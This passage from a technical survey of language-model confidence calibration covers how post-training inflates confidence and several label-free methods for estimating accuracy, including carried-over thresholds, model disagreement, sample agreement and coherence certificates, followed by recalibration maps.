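P(True) was harder to calibrate. When the model judged human-written answers, its probabilities were accurate except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. When it judged its own answers with no examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, calibration became reasonable, and adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. However, the examples came from the test set and included the correct verdicts, so the prompt supplied some outcomes.

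Kadavath and colleagues also trained a predictor called P(IK), for "I know", which estimates whether the model will answer a question correctly before it writes anything. They sampled 30 answers to each question and fine-tuned the model to predict the share that were correct. They trained one version on trivia questions alone and another on four kinds of task.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia: AUROC | Trained on trivia: Brier score | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Trained on four tasks: Brier score |
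|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The version trained on trivia had a higher AUROC on arithmetic than on trivia but a worse Brier score, so its ranking carried over to arithmetic without the right level of confidence. On the missing-word task, it gave low scores to almost every question. Its Brier score there was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have received by always answering 50%. On school mathematics, training on four tasks improved calibration but turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

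Finally, they tested models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce responses that people prefer. These models looked badly miscalibrated, but a single *temperature* of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. Applying a temperature T means raising each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. With T = 2.5, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.86 and 0.14. The fact that one value worked on all three tests suggests that the training had distorted the probabilities in a fairly uniform way. But nobody could know that the right value was 2.5 without comparing the probabilities with outcomes. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that a temperature cannot fix.

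Lamb et al. (2025), in *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*, later found that a single temperature also improves the calibration of confidence in the meaning of free-form answers. *Know When You're Wrong* reports results for five newer models as their developers released them. Their ECE, averaged over seven tasks, ranged from 0.11 to 0.26, even though their average AUROC was 0.75 to 0.81. Poor calibration is common in released models but not universal, since one of the five, GLM-4 9B, had an ECE below 0.09 on all four classification tasks.

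### Grouping answers by meaning

Open-ended questions have no fixed options whose probabilities one could read. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They grouped the answers by meaning, as for semantic entropy, but used the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. In the earlier example, seven of the ten answers mean Paris, so the confidence is 0.70.

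Let B be the function that assigns each answer z to a group. For a question x, the probability of group k is

π(k) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all answers z with B(z) = k.

The confidence C is the largest π(k), estimated from the 50 samples. The outcome Y is whether the largest group matches the reference answer. The model is *semantically calibrated* if C is perfectly calibrated in the sense defined earlier. This applies only to the largest group, so smaller groups with a 20% share, such as Lyon, need not be correct 20% of the time.

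### Why predicting text could produce the right level

A base model learns by minimising its log loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of real text, where p is the probability it gave to each token. Suppose that its largest group has a share of 70% on some set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. The part of the loss that depends on this share is

−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 = 0.696.

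Lowering the share to 60% would reduce this to 0.673. The model could do so by scaling down the probability of every answer in the largest group by the same factor and scaling up all the others, which would keep the relative probabilities of different wordings within each group the same. A well-trained model should already include this simple improvement, so the gap between 70% and 60% should not exist.

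However, the model writes one token at a time, so it has to make this adjustment from the first token onwards. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the adjusted probability of each possible next token is proportional to

(old probability) × [1 + (a − 1)g].

Here g is the chance that the answer will be in the largest group if the model writes that token next, and a is a constant that sets the size of the adjustment. Lowering the largest group's probability from 70% to 60% requires a = 0.643. If the first token is "Paris", g is 1, and after rescaling the token's probability falls to 6/7 of its original value. If it is "Lyon", g is 0, and the probability rises to 4/3 of its original value. An opening such as "The" could lead to either answer. If its g is 0.7, its probability stays the same, and the model has to make the adjustment later in the sentence.

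The model therefore has to estimate, before it writes anything, how likely it is to answer "Paris", but it does not have to determine whether Paris is correct. The theory predicts good calibration where a model can estimate its own distribution of answers in this way.

The argument has three steps, and only one has a full proof:

1. *Proved.* A model is perfectly calibrated in this sense on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment based on its confidence in the largest group would lower its expected loss on them. A more general theorem covers models that are nearly calibrated.

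2. *Assumed.* Base models have already made nearly all the loss-reducing adjustments that are easy for them to learn. Earlier work by Błasiok and colleagues proved a weaker result of this kind, but not for language models as developers actually train them.

3. *Partly proved.* The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can foresee its own answers. The proof shows that a small circuit could compute the new token probabilities from the old ones and the values of g. It does not show that training would find such a circuit.

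The theory also assumes that the test questions resemble the text the model learned from.

### Three predictions and their results

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of trivia or other factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after writing out its reasoning, which is known as *chain of thought*. The measure of calibration error was a smoothed version of ECE. The results for Qwen3-8B on the harder mathematics set are typical of the larger Qwen3 models:

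| Style of answer | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Word or phrase | 0.017 | 0.947 |
| Full sentence | 0.031 | 0.507 |
| Chain of thought | 0.203 | 0.126 |

The first prediction was that base models would be calibrated when they answered directly. Nearly all of them were, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, whereas Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with model size.

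The second prediction was that post-training by reinforcement learning or similar methods could break this calibration. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. A value as high as the 0.947 in the table would require almost complete confidence in answers that were almost all wrong. The set-up may have contributed, because Qwen models sometimes wrote out their reasoning when asked for a single word, and the researchers discarded those long responses.

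A comparison of three related versions of Mistral-7B is cleaner. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model to favour the preferred response in each pair. DPO is not strictly reinforcement learning, and in the conference version of their paper Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the worse calibration more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures".

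The third prediction was that chain of thought could break calibration, because a model that has to work out a problem cannot predict its answer beforehand. Base models that reasoned first were poorly calibrated on mathematics, but they were underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the rest scatter over wrong ones, the confidence is only 0.60, but if this happens on nearly every question, the most common answer is almost always right. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the easier mathematics set and overconfident on the harder one. In the table, reasoning even reduced the post-trained model's error.

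To test the proposed cause, the researchers also trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the model's final answers from the question alone, for all three styles of answer. The worse the add-on's predictions, the larger the model's calibration error tended to be. The errors were large when the models used chain of thought and when the smallest model wrote full sentences. This test needs questions but no correct answers, so someone could use it to judge whether a base model is likely to be calibrated. However, the experiment covered only one model family and one set of mathematics problems.

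The method also requires 50 answers per question, and its confidence depends on the sampling temperature. A lower temperature would make the answers agree more often, which would raise confidence without making the most common answer correct more often.

### How post-training inflates confidence

Log loss and a reward for correct answers favour different probabilities. Suppose that, on a set of questions the model cannot tell apart, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If the model gives A with probability q, its expected reward is

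0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest at q = 1. Its log loss is lowest at q = 0.6. A model that learns only from the reward should therefore move towards always answering A, and the share of A among its samples no longer reflects how often A is right.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, works on this principle. It samples several answers to a question, rewards the correct ones and makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that when researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, the variance of that confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The ranking can also get worse. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes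 experiments in which AUROC fell steadily during GRPO while accuracy rose.

Preferences can also inflate confidence through a reward model, a second model that some reinforcement learning uses to predict which responses people will like. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct, which trains the main model to sound sure.

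*Know When You're Wrong* compares copies of Qwen3-4B trained on the same data from seven tasks, using supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or DPO.

| Qwen3-4B, average of seven tasks | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO degrade confidence, but the table supports this only for DPO's AUROC. ECE fell under both methods, which the researchers attribute to higher accuracy. The released model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so its confidence had little room to rise. The experiment is better evidence that supervised fine-tuning can correct an overconfident model than that reinforcement learning makes a calibrated model less calibrated.

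Supervised fine-tuning made confidence thresholds useful again. In one application, the model looked up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer was below a chosen threshold. With the released model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because most confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

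Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found a similar contrast in three Qwen3 models. On commonsense questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE was 0.168 at the start, 0.060 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.148 after GRPO. Its accuracy was 80.5%, 81.3% and 83.8% at the same points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which is about 0.97 at the start, 0.87 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.99 after GRPO. On that assumption, GRPO reduced ECE only by making more answers correct. The starting models, labelled "base" in the paper, had already gone through post-training.

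This comparison also mixes the effect of the training method with the effect of reasoning, because the GRPO models reasoned before answering and the supervised ones did not. The confidence was the probability of the final answer token. Yaldiz and colleagues argue that this token only extracts a decision the reasoning has already reached, so its probability is close to 1 even when the reasoning is wrong. Chain of thought can therefore make the final token's probability too high and agreement among separate attempts too low in the same model.

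Supervised fine-tuning may harm calibration in ordinary post-training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows Mistral and Llama models from the base version through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The models' token probabilities became more concentrated at each stage, and the number of confident errors grew by a factor of up to 13.7. More concentrated probabilities can still be calibrated if accuracy rises to match. But general instruction tuning mostly teaches a style of response, so accuracy may not rise enough, whereas the two repair experiments trained models on correct answers to the same kinds of question as in the test.

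### The parts of a model that raise stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked inside two post-trained 3-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, for the cause of inflated stated confidence. Each model answered a question, then stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 99. The researchers measured this confidence internally as the difference between the model's raw scores for high numbers, such as 90, and for low numbers, such as 10.

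They then took cases in which the model was confidently wrong and replaced its answer with the correct one, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. In some of these cases, confidence fell sharply even though the answer was now right. They compared the model's internal activity before and after the swap and traced the high confidence to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of the difference between high and low scores. Mostly the same components appeared on all three question sets. These components responded to which answer the model had given, and whether that answer was correct made little difference.

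Adjusting the ten most important components improved calibration. One method, *steering*, subtracts part of the activity associated with overconfidence. Another, *mean ablation*, replaces a component's activity with a fixed average.

| PopQA, factual questions | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, unchanged | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, best steering strength | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unchanged | 0.570 | 0.495 |
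| Llama-3.2-3B, steering at medium strength | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |

For Llama, mean ablation had the lowest ECE but a worse Brier score than medium steering. This suggests the ablation pushed confidence towards a constant near the base rate, as in Signal C. The gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions, where the best settings reduced ECE by about 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama.

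These adjustments do not show that a model can set its own confidence to the right level, because the researchers needed correct answers to identify the confidently wrong cases and outcomes to see which steering strength worked best. They also did not study base models, so their suggestion that post-training strengthens these components remains a conjecture.

### Whether a base model's calibration is really internal

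Someone using a calibrated base model can get a probability without an answer key by sampling answers and measuring what share fall in the largest matching group. But the level of that probability came from outside the model. During pretraining, the loss compared each prediction with what a person had written, and much of that text states facts. The text acted as an *outcome anchor*, a set of checked outcomes that fixes the level of a signal, although nobody collected it for that purpose.

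A model trained to predict text can be miscalibrated where the text is wrong. If people who write about a topic repeat a false claim 70% of the time, the model minimises its loss by giving that claim a probability of 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues would therefore not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but they did not test it. Kadavath and colleagues tested it and found that their largest model was well calibrated, possibly because they showed it the true answer next to the misconception.

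Training a model on whether its answers are correct does not by itself set its confidence at the right level. GRPO checks answers against an answer key, which is more direct evidence of correctness than web text, but it tends to raise confidence too far because its reward does not depend on the probability the model gave. Log loss is a proper scoring rule that does depend on this probability. Some researchers have designed rewards that also score confidence, and others use the base model's confidence level to correct that of its post-trained version.

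Confidence may be at the right level for a set of questions as a whole but wrong for some part of the set. According to the theory, a model should be calibrated on several kinds of question at once if it can easily distinguish them and predict its own answers to each. Trivia and school mathematics are easy to distinguish. But a company's questions about its own unreleased products may resemble nothing in the pretraining text, in which case the theory gives no reason to expect the right level.

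## Finding out what can be known without labelled outcomes

Suppose that the signal from the 1,000-answer example marks 70% of a new set of answers "high" and 30% "low", and that nobody has checked any of them. At least two situations fit these scores:

| | Correct among "high" answers | Correct among "low" answers | Overall accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong case | 80% | 20% | 62% | 0.77 |
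| Weak case | 50% | 10% | 38% | 0.68 |

"High" answers are right more often than "low" ones in both cases, so the ordering is useful either way. But the probability that a "high" answer is right is 0.80 in the strong case and 0.50 in the weak case. Any calculation that uses only the scores gives the same result in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. Collecting more unchecked answers does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the 70:30 split more precise.

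Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value. Scores alone don't identify accuracy, or even whether "high" answers are correct more often than "low" ones. The scores would look the same if 20% of the "high" answers and 80% of the "low" ones were correct. Someone who trusts the ranking is therefore relying on an earlier test with labelled outcomes. Even an exact AUROC would not determine accuracy. If 69% of "high" answers and 5% of "low" ones were correct, AUROC would again be 0.77, but accuracy would be 50%.

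### Assumptions that would fix the level

Let h and l be the fractions of "high" and "low" answers that are correct. Overall accuracy is 0.7h + 0.3l. We can get the weights 0.7 and 0.3 from the scores, but not h or l.

It is enough to assume that answers with a given score are as likely to be right as they were on an earlier, labelled set of questions. If 80% of high-scoring answers and 20% of low-scoring answers were correct there, then h = 0.8 and l = 0.2, which rules out the weak case. Knowing only that the overall accuracy is 62% would not be enough, because a useless signal with h = l = 0.62 would give the same accuracy.

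We could instead assume that correct answers receive the same mix of scores as before, and that incorrect answers do too. On the labelled set, 90% of correct answers and 37% of incorrect ones were "high". If a is the accuracy on the new set, the share of "high" answers there should be 0.90a + 0.37(1 − a). Setting this equal to 0.70 gives an accuracy of 62% again.

The two assumptions agree here only because the share of "high" answers has not changed. If that share falls to 50%, they give different accuracies. Accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% if each score still implies the same chance of being right, but only about 25% if correct and incorrect answers each keep their old mix of scores. Both calculations use the same scores, so we cannot tell from the scores which assumption holds.

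These are versions of two standard assumptions in machine learning. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each label for a given input does not. Under *label shift*, the labels become more or less common but the mix of inputs within each label stays the same. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues worked through a similar conflict with two overlapping bell curves. They showed that any method that estimates accuracy correctly under one of these assumptions gives a wrong estimate under the other.

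They also proved a more general result. Suppose someone knows everything about the labelled data and the full distribution of the new inputs. That person can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if this information and their assumptions determine how likely each label is for each new input.

If what is known determines the chance of each label for every input, averaging over the inputs gives a classifier's accuracy. Otherwise, some classifier's accuracy cannot be determined. For example, if there are two labels, 0 and 1, two different rules for the chance of label 1, A and B, might both fit everything known. A classifier could then predict 0 wherever A gives label 1 a higher chance than B does, and 1 wherever A gives it a lower chance. Its error rate would be higher under A wherever the rules differ, so its accuracy would depend on which rule is true, and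 that cannot be determined from the data.

The proof uses a classifier chosen to reveal the difference between the rules. For a given model, the differences might cancel out across inputs, but no one can check this without outcomes.

### Carrying a threshold over from labelled data

Garg and colleagues nevertheless proposed a method that often works in practice, called average thresholded confidence. It uses labelled data from familiar questions and unlabelled data from new ones:

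1. Give each labelled example a score, such as the model's highest class probability or the negative of its entropy.
2. Find the threshold t at which the share of labelled examples scoring below t equals the model's error rate. With 380 errors in 1,000 examples, t lies just above the 380th lowest score.
3. Score the new examples. The share that falls below t is the estimated error rate.

The method allows some examples below t to be right. If 90 of the 380 wrong answers score above t, then 90 right answers must score below it, so the two kinds of mistake cancel out. The estimate for the new data is correct if these mistakes also cancel out there.

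The researchers tested this mainly on image classifiers, but also on some small text classifiers. They compared it with the simplest alternative, which uses the model's average confidence as the estimate of its accuracy. The figures below are average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, after the researchers adjusted the confidence with a temperature fitted to the familiar data.

| New data | Average confidence | Carried-over threshold |
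|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs collected afresh or in other styles | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes of each class | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The threshold gave the better estimate in every row, but an error of 11 to 18 points on new subtypes is too large for most decisions that depend on the level. Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple mathematical model with one reliable feature and one misleading one. The estimate there stays correct when only the misleading feature's link to the label changes, but becomes too high if the reliable feature's values move closer to the boundary between the classes.

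The method would give the same estimate in the strong and weak cases above because the scores are the same. When a model gives confident wrong answers on a new topic, no more of its scores fall below the threshold.

### Disagreement between models

Another way to estimate accuracy is to train a model twice and count how often the two copies disagree. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data, changing only random details such as the starting weights or the order of the examples. The disagreement rate on unlabelled images was close to the error rate on labelled ones. The error rate was usually between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

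This result is surprising because two classifiers with 10% error rates could disagree on anywhere from 0% of the images, if they made identical mistakes, to 20%, if they never misclassified the same image.

Jiang and colleagues proved that calibration would explain it. Imagine training many copies and looking at images that 70% of the copies call a cat and 30% call a dog. Two random copies disagree on such an image with probability

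1 − 0.7² − 0.3² = 0.42.

If the votes are calibrated, 70% of these images show cats and 30% show dogs. A random copy is then wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 0.42. But if only 10% of the images show cats, the error rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, while the disagreement rate stays at 0.42.

The theorem holds for any data on which the whole collection of copies is calibrated, including unfamiliar data, but it does not explain why trained networks should be calibrated. In experiments with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the disagreement between networks pretrained on ImageNet came close to their error rate for most combinations of training and test style. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

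Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this reasoning is circular. The disagreement rate is the error rate that the collection of models predicts for itself, and checking that prediction requires measuring calibration on the new data, which takes labels. In their experiments, calibration got worse as the models disagreed more, even on familiar kinds of image, so one cannot safely assume that it carries over from familiar data. The estimate is therefore least reliable where errors are likely to be common. Jiang and colleagues added a caveat about the circularity to the final version of their paper.

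The results can vary a lot between datasets. In the comparison by Garg and colleagues, accuracy estimates based on disagreement between two models were off by an average of 6.2 points on the ImageNet photographs, 17.9 on the Amazon reviews and 23.5 on the new subtypes in Living-17.

### Using a second answer in place of an outcome

There is no need to train a second copy of a language model, because sampling the same model twice can produce two different answers. As the previous section described, agreement between samples from a base model often has the right level. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) uses agreement between only two answers per question to correct the confidence of post-trained reasoning models.

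Let S be the chance that a fresh answer to the same question would match the first one. Measuring S for a single question takes many samples. But if B is 1 when a second answer matches and 0 when it does not, the average of B over many questions with the same score U equals the average of S over those questions:

E[B | U] = E[S | U].

For example, suppose the model's first answers to 100 questions each have an average token probability of about 0.95, and the second answer agrees with the first on 72 of them. The method then replaces 0.95 with 0.72. It does this for all scores at once using isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. When the system is in use, the model writes one answer and the function converts its score.

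The score can be the token probability or the output of a probe trained to predict agreement. With a probe, half the questions are used to train it and the other half to fit the step function. A model trained on all the questions, without fitting a step function, had about twice the calibration error.

The experiments covered nine models on two sets of mathematics problems and six of those models on three sets of factual questions, 36 combinations in all. For each combination, the method was fitted on 400 questions without labelled outcomes and tested on 600 with them. The results below are averages over all 36.

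| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, unchanged | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Token probability, corrected by agreement | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Agreement probe, two answers per question | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Agreement probe, five answers per training question | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Agreement among 100 samples for each test question | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
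| Probe and correction fitted to real outcomes | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

Correcting the token probabilities reduced ECE by about two thirds without using any outcomes. It did not improve how they ranked the answers, because the step function can create ties but cannot reverse the order of two answers. The probe improved the ranking because it used the hidden state. A version that represented the question and answer with a different model's hidden states did almost as well, so the method can also work with commercial models whose hidden states users cannot access.

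The method's mathematical guarantee covers only how well its confidence matches agreement. As the number of questions n used to fit the step function grows, the average calibration error with respect to agreement shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/6), apart from a logarithmic factor. This rate is slow, since halving n^(−1/6) takes 64 times as many questions. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is loose at the sample sizes they used.

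For real outcomes Y and final confidence C, a second source of error remains:

|E[Y | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Y − S | C]|.

The guarantee covers only the first term on the right. The second term is the gap between how often the model's two answers match and how often the model is correct, which nobody can measure without outcomes. Suppose the second answer matches 80% of the "high" answers in both the strong and the weak case. The method assigns those answers a confidence of 0.80 in both cases, which is right in the strong case and 0.30 too high in the weak one.

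The gap between agreement and correctness is largest when a model keeps repeating the same error, because taking more samples does not reveal it. In the experiments, agreement among 100 samples had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 on mathematics but 0.144 on factual questions. With that many samples, chance variation in the measured agreement cannot explain most of the larger error, so agreement was a poorer substitute for correctness on the factual questions.

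### Proving miscalibration from logical contradictions

When a model's scores contradict each other, the contradiction can prove that some of them are wrong, even without labelled outcomes. For example, a model might give an average probability of 0.8 to "Is A true?" and also 0.8 to "Is A false?". The true frequencies add up to 1, but these averages add up to 1.6, so their errors must total at least 0.6, an average of at least 0.3 per question.

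*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) developed this idea into a general method for proving a minimum calibration error, which it calls a certificate. Its main example has four equally common pairs of answers. The average answer to each question is ½, so the averages add up to 1 and give no evidence of calibration error.

We can find a hidden contradiction by treating each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. A bettor may buy or sell one ticket for each question and counts only the profit guaranteed whether or not A is true.

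| Price of "A" | Price of "not A" | Certain profit if each bet depends only on its own price | Certain profit if bets can depend on both prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| 0 | ¾ | ¼ | ¼ |
| 1 | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Average per pair | | ⅛ | ⅜ |
| Average per question | | 1/16 | 3/16 |

In the third row, the bettor buys both tickets for ¾ and collects 1, because exactly one of them must pay. In the fourth row, she sells both for 1¼ and pays out 1. In the first two rows, she would need to buy "not A" when "A" costs 0 and sell it when "A" costs 1. A rule that depends only on the price of "not A" cannot do this, because that price is ½ in both rows.

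If the answers to each question were calibrated, tickets at any price would pay back that price on average, so no rule based on each ticket's own price could make an expected profit. The certain profit of 1/16 per question therefore proves that the ECE, averaged over the two questions, is at least 1/16. These answers can't prove a larger bound, because if A is true exactly when its price is 1, all the answers about "A" are correct and the average error is exactly 1/16.

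The 3/16 figure is for a stricter kind of calibration, which requires the frequencies to be right for each pair of answers. Someone who reported it as the ordinary calibration error would claim three times as much error as they could prove from the answers.

This exact minimum can jump when the answers barely change. If only the first two rows occur, the minimum is zero. But if the two prices of ½ become 0.499 and 0.501, the bettor can tell the rows apart, and the minimum rises above ¼. Rounding the prices to two decimals brings it back to zero. To make the certificate stable, Kato limits how quickly the bets may change with the price, though this can lower the certificate.

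Kato tested four systems on two collections of short texts, news articles from AG News and encyclopedia entries from DBpedia. Two of the systems, the commercial model Jev and the open model Eikos-4B, return probabilities for named options instead of text. The other two were Qwen3.5-4B, which Eikos-4B is built on, and a classifier based on DeBERTa, a smaller language model. For each news article, a system had to choose one of four topics. It also had to give, for each topic separately, the probability that the article belonged to it and the probability that it did not.

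The bets on each text depended only on earlier texts, and Kato registered the procedure before collecting the data for the certificates.

| | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.029 | None |
| Eikos-4B | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.185 | 0.194 |
| DeBERTa classifier | 0.070 | 0.032 |

All seven certificates became positive, each after between 170 and 1,580 texts. The probability of wrongly declaring any of the systems miscalibrated was at most 5%. Jev had no certificate for DBpedia because a pilot test on 200 texts did not meet the criterion for collecting more data. The certificates were between about half and nine tenths of the calibration error estimated from the true labels.

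A certificate applies to the set of questions as a whole and does not show which answers are wrong. If the probabilities given for "A" and "not A" sum to more than 1, the entire error could be in either one. A single question cannot produce a positive certificate unless its answer is logically certain, because any stated probability could be the true frequency. The proof also depends on someone entering the logical relations between questions correctly. If the listed topics are entered as covering every article but do not, a calibrated system could receive a positive certificate.

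A certificate of zero means only that the answers do not rule out calibration. Suppose a model always gives 0.9 to "A" and 0.1 to "not A", while A is true only half the time. The answers never contradict each other, so no bettor can be certain of a profit, but each probability is wrong by 0.4. Signal B from the first section would also get a certificate of zero if its user calculated the chance of an error as one minus the confidence. Kato gives an example in which removing contradictions lowers the certificate to zero but increases the ordinary calibration error.

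### Choosing which answers to withhold

Withholding the least confident answers requires only a good ranking. Withholding all the "low" answers raises the accuracy of the answers given from 62% to 80% in the strong case and from 38% to 50% in the weak case. The user benefits either way, but she cannot tell which accuracy she has obtained.

In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) trained models to make this choice themselves. For each of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they ranked factual questions by the average log probability of the model's answer. They then trained the model to reply "I'm not sure" to the lowest-ranked questions and to keep its own answer to the others. For comparison, they trained a second version to say "I'm not sure" wherever an answer key showed the original model was wrong. A separate language model graded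 the answers to 700 test questions.

| | Wrong answers, original model | Wrong answers, trained with an answer key | Wrong answers, trained without one | Share of questions answered, trained without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71% | 40% | 39% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% | 15% | 16% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 21% | 18% | 19% |

The percentages of wrong answers count only the questions each model answered. The researchers found no statistically detectable difference between the two kinds of training in any of the six models. This does not prove the two are equally good, because the confidence intervals did not include variation between training runs. The improvement also came with a large drawback, since the models trained without an answer key declined to answer between 62% and 92% of the questions.

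Labels also played a small part in this comparison, because Asaria and colleagues had the label-free version decline as many questions as the version trained with an answer key. Without labels, a developer could still decide to answer the top 38% of questions, but would not know how many of those answers were wrong.

As with agreement, confident errors are the main weakness. The original signal had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86, but on 36% of all questions the model gave a wrong answer too confidently for the method to flag it. This figure presumably comes from a setting with far fewer declined questions, because wrong answers made up at most about 7% of all questions in the matched comparison. The training can reinforce such errors because it teaches the model to repeat its own confident answers.

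## Setting the level with labelled outcomes

Checking a few dozen answers would distinguish the strong case from the weak one. Of 50 "high" answers, about 40 should be correct in the strong case and about 25 in the weak case. *Recalibration* uses outcomes like these to turn a raw score into a probability without changing the model.

### The procedure

1. Draw a random sample of questions from the population on which the signal will be used. Run the model on them and record its scores.
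2. Determine whether each answer is correct.
3. Split the sample into two parts by question.
4. Fit a recalibration map, a function that turns scores into probabilities, on one part.
5. On the other part, compare the new probabilities with the raw scores and with a constant equal to the base rate, using both the Brier score and ECE.

When labels are scarce, *cross-fitting* lets every answer be used for both fitting and testing. With the answers split into five parts, one fits five maps, each on four parts, and applies each map to the part left out of its fitting.

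The sample has to be random because it sets the base rate as well as the shape of the map. Random sampling can be wasteful when a model is rarely wrong. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five models on three sets of mathematics problems, and one model got 97% of the easiest set right. Fifty random answers from that set would contain one or two errors, too few to show how confident the model is when it is wrong. The researchers suggest including more errors in the sample. Anyone who does so must weight each answer by one over its chance of selection, or the map's base rate of correct answers will be too low.

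### Four recalibration maps

Three of the common maps work on the log-odds of the confidence, logit(c) = log(c / (1 − c)). The function σ turns log-odds back into a probability. Signal B gave 0.99 to the "high" answers and 0.90 to the "low" ones. The table shows how each map changes these values when fitted to all 1,000 outcomes. The first three maps in the table are fitted to minimise log loss.

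| Map | Formula | 0.99 becomes | 0.90 becomes | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept shift | σ(logit(c) + b) | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Temperature scaling | σ(logit(c) / T) | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Platt scaling | σ(a · logit(c) + b) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Isotonic regression | the non-decreasing f that minimises Σ (yᵢ − f(cᵢ))² | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

An intercept shift adds the same amount, here −3.3, to every log-odds value. It corrects the average but can't fix scores that are too spread out or too close together.

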